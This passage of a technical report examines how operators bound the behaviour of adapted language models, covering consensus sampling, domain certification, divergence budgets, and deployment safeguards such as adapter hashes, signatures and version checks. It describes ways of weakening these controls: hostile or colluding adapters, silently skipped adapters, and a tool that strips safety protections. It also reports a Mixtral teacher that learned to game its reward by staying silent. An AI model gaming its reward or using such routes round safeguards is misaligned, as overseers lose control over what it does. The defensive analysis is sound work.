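This applies directly to a base model and one adapted version, with s = 1. Suppose the base model would give a particular harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the adapted model 50% of the time. On each attempt, the software has about a 25% chance of drawing that answer and, if it does, a 0.04% chance of accepting it, so the answer gets through 0.01% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance that it gets through is at most 0.1%, the tenfold cap derived above.

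The method works well only if the models often agree. For two models, the chance that the system declines to answer is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum, over every possible answer, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. With R = 10, the system declines 11% of the time if Z is 0.2, but 90% of the time if Z is 0.01. Long answers make declining more likely because differences between the models multiply with each token. If the adapted model is twice as likely as the base model to choose each of 100 tokens, it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to give the whole answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on short, constrained outputs, so the method might suit a yes-or-no decision about referring a patient but not a discharge letter. With s = 1, a hostile adapter can also force the system to decline everything.

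In a small test with images, one of three sources hid a secret number in each picture. Choosing a source at random gave an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave no unsafe images in 30 trials at any setting of R, and with R = 4 it always returned an image. The test mainly checked that the method works as designed, since the unsafe source was easy to distinguish by its probabilities.

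An operator could also use the base model with two medical adapters from different authors and set s = 2. A frank clinical answer could get through if both adapters were likely to give it, even if the base model was not. The guarantee would depend on at least two of the three models being safe, so it would fail if both adapters had the same fault. Kalai and colleagues didn't test adapters in this way. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models that appear unsafe for a task. But if there were only one adapter, excluding it would leave only the base model.

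Another approach replaces the base model with a guide that knows only one field. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, train a small guide on text from the permitted domain and let a larger model write the answers. The software accepts an answer of N tokens only if the larger model is at most 2ᵐᴺ times as likely as the guide to write it, where m sets the allowance per token. After up to T attempts, the probability of any particular answer y is at most

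2ᵐᴺ × T × G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability for it. The larger model doesn't appear in this bound, so it holds whichever adapter that model has loaded. It also holds for any prompt, because the guide never reads the prompt.

The bound can still be useful for long answers because the guide's probability shrinks with length while the allowance grows. With m = 2, the allowance is a factor of 4 per token. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1%, the bound shrinks by a factor of 25 with every token. If the guide gives each token 30%, the bound grows and soon exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing.

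However, the bound applies to each answer separately, and a harmful answer can be worded in a vast number of ways. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers is impractical, so they check a sample. The method also limits the model's topic more than its conduct. One of their guides was for medical questions, and such a guide might give a high probability to an accurate account of a lethal dose, whether the reader was a clinician or someone planning a poisoning.

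Mixing scores can guarantee a limit on how far the output diverges from a trusted model if the software adjusts the mixing weight at every token. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop models from copying books. At each step, its software keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the trusted model within a budget, and the sum of these budgets limits the divergence over the whole answer. In a test pairing a 70-billion-parameter model with a trusted model of 1.8 billion parameters, the best setting that removed at least 75% of the excess copying slowed writing by only about 10%. The slowdown would be greater if a base model served as the trusted reference for its own adapter, because the reference would be as large as the adapted model.

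This guarantee limits average divergence, so it limits rare harms only weakly. If a harm has probability p under the trusted model, making it certain uses ln(1/p) of the budget, which is 9.2 for a 1 in 10,000 harm. The smallest budget He and colleagues tried was 0.1 per token, or 20 over 200 tokens, which is more than enough to make such a harm certain. Even a total budget of 1 would let its probability rise to about 16%. They also offer a version that limits the worst-case ratio, but that version made the writing less factual, though more fluent.

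Other methods use a risk score instead of a trusted model's probabilities. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a guard and calculates an upper limit on risk that holds with high probability for a given model configuration. Loading a new adapter changes the configuration, so the operator would presumably have to recalculate the limit.

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) presents a method that chooses among several candidate answers and a fixed safe reply, and limits how much riskier the choice can be than the safe reply. Its guarantee assumes that scoring errors are limited. By default, the model scores its own candidates, so a domain adapter could distort the scores as well as the answers. The method also works with a separate guard as the scorer, which avoids this problem.

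### When the trusted model is itself a risk

Keeping a model close to a trusted base model helps only if the base model rules out the behaviour we want to prevent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a base model trained to imitate people may not rule it out. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has too little evidence to predict with certainty what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Simple actions get more of this probability than complicated ones. Training that rewards a model for results can make such an action common without moving the model far from the base model.

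Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. After a simple, unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safe the people being imitated are. Adding training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

They also tested the idea on a real model, Mixtral, which played a teacher and received a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Training limited the total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but staying silent added little more. Another language model preferred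 the original teacher in 85% of comparisons with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20.

A total of 10 is enough to make an event certain if the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even 1 in 22,026 real teaching conversations. The base model was therefore more likely to behave this way than the people it had learned from, and a limit set relative to the base model had the same error.

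Their argument applies most directly to adapters trained for reward. An ordinary medical adapter learns from sample answers, so its training doesn't favor loopholes in the same way, though a hostile author might look for them. A strict cap on whole answers would still hold mathematically, but only relative to a base model that might be wrong about what a good doctor would do.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which would use several plausible accounts of how the trusted people behave. It would give each action the lowest probability it has under any of these accounts, and request help from a person when the accounts differ. If one of the accounts were correct, a system that stayed close to this model would be at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might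 approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

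## Deployed systems: who loads adapters, and how they are removed or swapped

The limits companies document for their adapter services are mostly simpler than the projections and probability caps tested above. Companies decide who may train or load an adapter, which base model version it runs on, and how long it stays available. Their documents describe these rules, but not how often customers follow the documents' advice or how well the rules would hold against a hostile adapter author.

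### Four services and their rules

Apple let app developers train LoRAs for the language model built into its devices. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* lists several reasons for making one, including needing a subject expert or a model that follows a particular style, format or policy, so these adapters could carry norms as well as skills. Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes and worked with only one version of the system model. Developers had to train a new adapter when that model changed, and offer several if their users had different versions of the operating system. Any member of Apple's developer program could train an adapter and test it locally, but shipping it in an app required a permission called an entitlement. Apple told developers to evaluate their adapters for safety but let them choose the tests.

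The arrangement lasted one generation of operating systems. The final version of the toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of iOS, macOS or Apple's other systems. When a developer asked about an update, a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirmed that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, but gave no reason.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. The company sells access to fine-tuned models on its own servers rather than adapter files, but the questions about control are much the same. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the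 company said that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and prompting is now cheaper and faster.

Neither company mentioned safety in its statement, so the closures aren't evidence that either one judged adapters too dangerous. Fine-tuning is still available elsewhere. In February 2026, Microsoft extended it for current customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to a post on the company's blog (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Sawers reported in May that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

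OpenAI also ran continuous automated safety tests on its customers' fine-tuned models and monitored their use, according to its announcement *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). A thread title from May 2026 on OpenAI's community forum reports internal errors in a refusal test on fine-tuning jobs, so some test of this kind was apparently still running. Such a test could catch the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI's announcement gives no pass mark.

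IBM instead builds the adapters into the model file. Its *Granite Switch* toolkit combines a base model with separately trained adapters, and the 3-billion-weight model that IBM (2026) released on 5 May contains twelve of them. An added layer reads control tokens, which are special markers that the application places in the text, and applies the adapter that each one specifies. Without a marker, the base model runs unchanged. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* gives two reasons for this design: modularity, because separate teams can build, test and replace the parts, and cost, because a small model with the right adapter can match a larger one on a narrow task.

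Some of these adapters check safety. IBM says its Guardian adapters judge whether text a model receives or writes meets given criteria, which avoids running a separate guard model. A related adapter checks whether an answer satisfies a list of requirements. When IBM Research prompted the 3-billion-weight model to do this without the adapter, its balanced accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing. The adapter raised it to 84%, so almost all of the model's ability to make this check comes from the adapter.

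The toolkit's preferred adapter type is a variant of LoRA that Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Activated LoRA*. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, and an ordinary LoRA changes those results, so switching adapters means processing the whole conversation again. An activated LoRA changes the weights only for tokens after its marker and reuses the base model's stored results for everything before it. This is meant to save time, but it might also make safety checks more reliable. Duan's monitors often failed because an adapter had changed the activations they read. In Granite Switch, each adapter reads only the base model's stored results and never another adapter's, so a Guardian check should avoid that problem, though this is an inference from the design rather than a measured result.

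Thinking Machines gives its customers the most freedom. Its Tinker service, which trains LoRAs on open-weight models, became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). Customers can download an archive with the adapter's weights and configuration (Thinking Machines, *Downloading Weights*), upload the adapter to Hugging Face, or publish it within Tinker for other users to load. Only the owner of a training run can publish or unpublish the result, but unpublishing doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

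### Restrictions disappear, permissions fail safe

An adapter can stop working in several ways, regardless of who controls loading. How much this matters depends on whether the adapter makes the base model stricter or more permissive.

In the toy model above, the model refuses any request with a refusal score above zero. Suppose the base model gives a question about a law firm's former client a score of −2. A legal adapter that adds 5 raises the score to 3, so the model refuses. Without the adapter, the score is −2 and the model reveals the client's information. Suppose the base model also gives a chemist's question a score of 4. A chemistry adapter that subtracts 6 lowers the score to −2, so the model answers, but it refuses if the adapter isn't loaded.

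If an adapter that grants a permission goes missing, the system therefore fails safe, provided that the base model refuses by default, whereas losing an adapter that carries a restriction also removes the restriction. The table covers other changes and gives a safeguard for each.

| What happens | Adapter with a restriction | Adapter with a permission | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't load it | Restriction disappears | Base model refuses again | Return an error, not the base model's answer |
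| Another file takes its place | Restriction may disappear | Permission may widen | Access rules, file hashes and signatures |
| Someone merges it into the base model | Restriction stays on | Every user of that model gets the permission | Keep permissions separate; test and sign the merged model |
| It runs together with other adapters | Others may cancel it | Permission may spread to other fields | Test the combination in use |
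| Someone trains it further | Restriction may weaken | Permission may widen or shrink | Keep the weights in custody and test again |
| The base model changes | Restriction may stop working | Effect becomes unpredictable | Version check, then retraining |

This favours a base model that is more cautious than most professions need, with adapters that relax it for people who have shown their credentials. Tan and colleagues designed PALETTE for that arrangement. The system then fails safe if an adapter doesn't load, but a clinician may need the answer at that moment.

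However, norms stricter than the general rules can't work this way. Nobody would put the Arab publisher's ban on pork and alcohol in a base model meant for everyone, and confidentiality towards a particular client is also too specific for the base. If these norms are in an adapter, they apply only while the adapter is loaded and working.

### When the software skips an adapter

Serving software can leave out an adapter without anyone intending it. Some of the models run by vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, need a particular adapter whenever the input includes sound or images, so operators can set a default adapter for each type. But vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that the program allows only one adapter per prompt. If a prompt includes two types of input and each has its own default, vLLM applies neither. Leaving out a transcription adapter makes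 the transcript worse. If an operator used the same feature for adapters that carried restrictions, sending a recording together with a picture would switch off both.

An adapter can also load only partially or incorrectly. vLLM has a performance-tuning setting that applies adapters only to chosen parts of the model. An adapter that learned its restriction through other parts would lose some or all of that restriction. For one family of models, the operator can declare how the adapter's weights are arranged, and vLLM doesn't check the declaration. If it is wrong, the adapter loads without an error but the model produces garbage.

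In Granite Switch, the application's code determines which checks run. The adapter for a Guardian check is always in the file, but the check does nothing unless the code calls it. If a developer adds a new page to a hospital's website and forgets the call, that page doesn't have the check. The base model still has its own refusals, which the check was meant to supplement.

The simplest safeguard is for the application to return an error whenever a required adapter or check is missing, so that the base model never answers without it. The operator can also send a test request that the adapter should decline but the base model would answer. If the model answers, the restriction isn't working, even if the server lists the adapter as loaded. The same test catches adapters that loaded only partially.

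### Loading and replacing adapters while the server runs

An operator can give the serving program vLLM a fixed list of adapters when the server starts, or allow changes while it runs. NVIDIA's Dynamo, another serving program, also loads and unloads adapters without a restart, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*. Changing adapters on a running server is convenient for a company with hundreds of adapters that can't all fit in memory, but it lets more people change the model's norms and makes those people harder to identify.

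In vLLM, loading adapters at run time is off by default, and an operator has to turn on two settings to allow it. vLLM's *Security* says this is not secure and tells operators to restrict the loading commands to trusted administrators. vLLM's page on adapters advises against using the feature in production, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for managing such servers, writes that the setting is still not unusual in production, because people copy configurations from test systems without reviewing them, but it gives no count.

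When run-time loading is on, an administrator can replace an adapter with a new one under the same name, so an auditor can't rely on a name such as "medical" to identify a particular set of weights. Developers use this feature in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions of an adapter and the server has to use the latest. An optional plug-in for vLLM also loads adapters on request. If a request names an adapter that the server hasn't loaded, the plug-in searches for it in an approved folder or online store and loads the file it finds. Anyone who can send requests can then influence which adapters the server loads, and anyone who can write to the store has more influence.

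vLLM's password feature protects the commands for loading adapters, but not some other commands on the same server, including one that updates the model's weights. A hospital that relied on the password alone could control who loads adapters and still leave the base model open to change. vLLM's developers therefore recommend putting a gateway in front of the server that lets through only the commands users need.

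Red Hat's advice for production is stricter than vLLM's. It recommends loading only approved adapters when the server starts, keeping them in a private store, and identifying each one by its hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing one weight gives a different hash. A server that accepts only adapters with listed hashes will therefore reject an unlisted replacement, even if it has the right name.

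vLLM also lets the operator set a maximum rank for adapters. This is the only limit in its documentation on adapters that resembles the mathematical limits discussed earlier, and its purpose is to save memory. The advice is to set it to the highest rank among the adapters in use. It wouldn't protect refusals, because a rank-one update can be enough to erase a refusal score in the toy model, and every server that accepts adapters has to allow at least rank one.

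Some researchers have let the model choose its own adapters. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) reports that the model's choices sometimes worked better than a fixed rule that picked adapters by file type. The experiment covered one base model, two adapters and synthetic tasks, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work with dozens of professional adapters. The experiment does suggest that a restriction shouldn't be in an adapter that the model can switch off.

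### What a signature proves

A list of hashes works well inside one company. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger also needs a digital signature to confirm that the hash came from the right publisher. Google (2025) says signatures are needed because people can't tell whether someone has tampered with a model by inspecting its weights.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signing format that treats a model as a bundle of files. The publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The person who downloads the bundle recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. The check fails if a file or the list has changed.

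It matters that the signature covers the whole bundle, because a signature on the weights alone would still pass if someone changed the adapter's configuration file. That file usually contains the constant α, which multiplies the update, so doubling α doubles the update's effect without changing B or A.

The signature also has to be tied to a person or organisation. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system that does this with a certificate valid for about long enough to sign one model. The certificate names the developer or the automated process that made the model, and the system records the signing in a log. A company that watches the log can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

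A valid signature therefore shows that the named publisher signed the files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the adapter behaves well. If a careless author signs an adapter that weakens a model's refusals, the signature only ensures that users receive that adapter unchanged. A hostile author can also sign a file, though the signature makes it easier to trace.

Signing doesn't prevent several other problems. An old version of an adapter still has a valid signature after its publisher finds a fault and replaces it, so an operator also needs a list of current versions. A signed adapter can run on the wrong base model or alongside another adapter that cancels its effect. The server may check an adapter file when loading it and later swap in something else. A signature also doesn't record how the adapter was trained. Sigstore's developers describe trusted records of that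 kind as a future step, and Red Hat advises companies to keep their own records of who trained each adapter, on which base model and with what data.

Signing is in use for whole models. NVIDIA, for example, signs each model version with the OpenSSF format. Adapters seem to be further behind. Red Hat claims that nobody signs or scans files in the format that most adapters use. NVIDIA's practice suggests this is an exaggeration, since many full models use that format too, but Red Hat sells security software and is in a position to see what its customers do.

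### Merging, stacking and further training

Merging an adapter into the model makes restrictions safer and permissions riskier, the reverse of loading it separately. A merged model has no separate adapter, as Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* explains, so a restriction can't be lost through a failure to load it, and a permission can't be withdrawn by unloading it. If a hospital merged PALETTE's chemistry adapter into its model, every receptionist who used the model would get the chemist's permissions, and a check for loaded adapters would find none.

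So an operator could merge the restrictions that should apply to everyone into the base model and keep the permissions in separate files. The merged model would need its own tests and signature, since the signatures on the original base model and adapter don't cover the new file. Merging protects against loading mistakes, but not against someone who retrains the merged weights. Most hardened models also failed to withstand retraining.

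Stacking adapters is riskier because their effects combine. Sometimes this happens by accident, as in Tan and colleagues' tests of paired adapters, and sometimes by design. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that adapters harmless on their own can be unsafe together, so a platform can't rely on checking them one at a time.

Testing every combination of adapters soon becomes impossible, but an operator has to test only the combinations it serves. With ten adapters, a server that runs at most two at once has 55 cases to test (10 single adapters and 45 pairs), while a server that runs one at a time has only 10. vLLM's limit of one adapter per prompt therefore also reduces testing, and Granite Switch similarly applies one adapter at a time at each position in the text. With either design, an operator can still merge two adapters and load the result as one, so the server has to treat a merged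 adapter as a new one.

The tests should cover more than the adapter's own field, because adapters can have side effects outside it, as PALETTE's cybersecurity adapter did on general harms. Red Hat points out that accuracy on the intended task isn't a security test, and recommends adding requests designed to expose bad behaviour, including some with confidential-looking content and some where the model should take no action.

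Further training raises the same problem. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how customers can save the full state of a training run and continue it later. A law firm can use this to train on new examples, but the adapter at step 200 is no longer the one it tested at step 100. If the new examples include answers to questions that the old adapter was supposed to decline, the restriction may weaken without anyone changing a rule. The new version has a new hash, so a server that accepts only approved hashes will reject it until someone tests and approves it.

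### When the base model changes

An adapter is a correction to particular weights. If BA was trained to work with W, and the company replaces W with a new version V, the layer computes (V + BA)x, which nobody has trained or tested. For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and the old model refuses when the first is above zero. A legal adapter enforces a restriction by adding 5 to the first number. If the new model bases refusals on the second number instead, the adapter still fits and adds 5 to the first, but it no longer enforces the restriction.

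Apple's version check was meant to stop this kind of mismatch. According to an August 2025 post on Apple's developer forums, each adapter carried a signature identifying its base model, and the system compared that signature with the model on the device. If they didn't match, the system reported that it found no compatible adapter. This is one developer's account, but it fits Apple's instruction to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit.

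vLLM, by contrast, lets operators record the name of an adapter's base model, but mainly so that the server can display it. An older way of listing adapters, which still works, leaves the name out. The publisher of an adapter could also put the hash of the intended base model in a signed configuration file. That would protect the statement from tampering, but it would protect the user only if the serving software compared it with the model actually running.

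A version check makes an otherwise silent failure visible, but the application still has to handle it properly. If an app receives Apple's error and continues with the plain system model, any restriction the adapter imposed no longer applies. Under OS 27, this problem affects every custom adapter. A developer who relied on an adapter to enforce a policy has to rewrite the policy as instructions, enforce it with a separate check, or withdraw the feature.

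OpenAI's customers face a similar change without any mismatch, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still in service, along with their mini versions, end on 14 January 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the shutdown and eight days after the last date for new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already listed October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Sawers reports that OpenAI isn't adding new models to the fine-tuning service, so customers can't repeat their training on the replacement.

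OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. If a company's fine-tuned model was stricter than its base, those requests should include some that the old model declined. Everyday requests alone would show that the new model writes good letters, but not that it now discusses former clients.

### Who holds the file

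Most of these safeguards depend on who holds the adapter and the base model. If the provider keeps both, as Tan and colleagues propose, it can withdraw a permission at once when someone loses a licence, and no one else can merge the adapter, stack it or train it further. They also expect separate adapters to make it easier to audit who has which permissions. So far their system is a design supported by experiments. OpenAI also kept both in its service but, according to its public description, applied one set of usage policies to all customers and didn't check professional credentials.

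A provider that keeps custody of adapters can withdraw useful ones as well as dangerous ones, as OpenAI's remaining customers will experience in January. A Tinker customer who has downloaded both an adapter and its open-weight base model can keep using them for years, and no later change to Tinker can alter how they behave. A hospital that has spent months validating a system might reasonably prefer that arrangement.

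The same freedom means the original developer can't control copies on other people's machines. Users had made more than 3,500 altered open models with a single tool for removing safety protections, and those models had been downloaded 13 million times, according to the tool's creator in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Version checks and access rules don't restrain people who deliberately run such models, but a signature can still help someone who wants the original, since an altered copy won't match the developer's signed list of files.
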